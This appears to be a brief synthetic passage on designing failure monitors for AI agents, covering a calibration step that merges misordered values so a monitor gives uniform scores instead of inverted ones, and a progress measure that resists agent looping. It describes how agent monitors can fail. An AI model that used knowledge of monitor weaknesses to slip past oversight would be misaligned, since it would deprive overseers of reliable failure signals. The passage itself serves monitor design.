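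A designer can also build abstention into the step that converts the statistic into a failure probability. Gneiting and Vogel describe a procedure that merges neighboring values whenever their observed failure rates are in the wrong order. If the designer assumes that high values mean failure but the failure rate falls steadily as the value rises, the procedure merges the whole scale into one value. Every run then gets the same score, so the monitor can't separate failures from successes, but it doesn't rank them backwards.

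The remaining fallback is to add a measure of progress, as the robot monitor Sentinel does. A count of completed subgoals or verified facts would be safer than a count of steps, because steps also accumulate while an agent loops.
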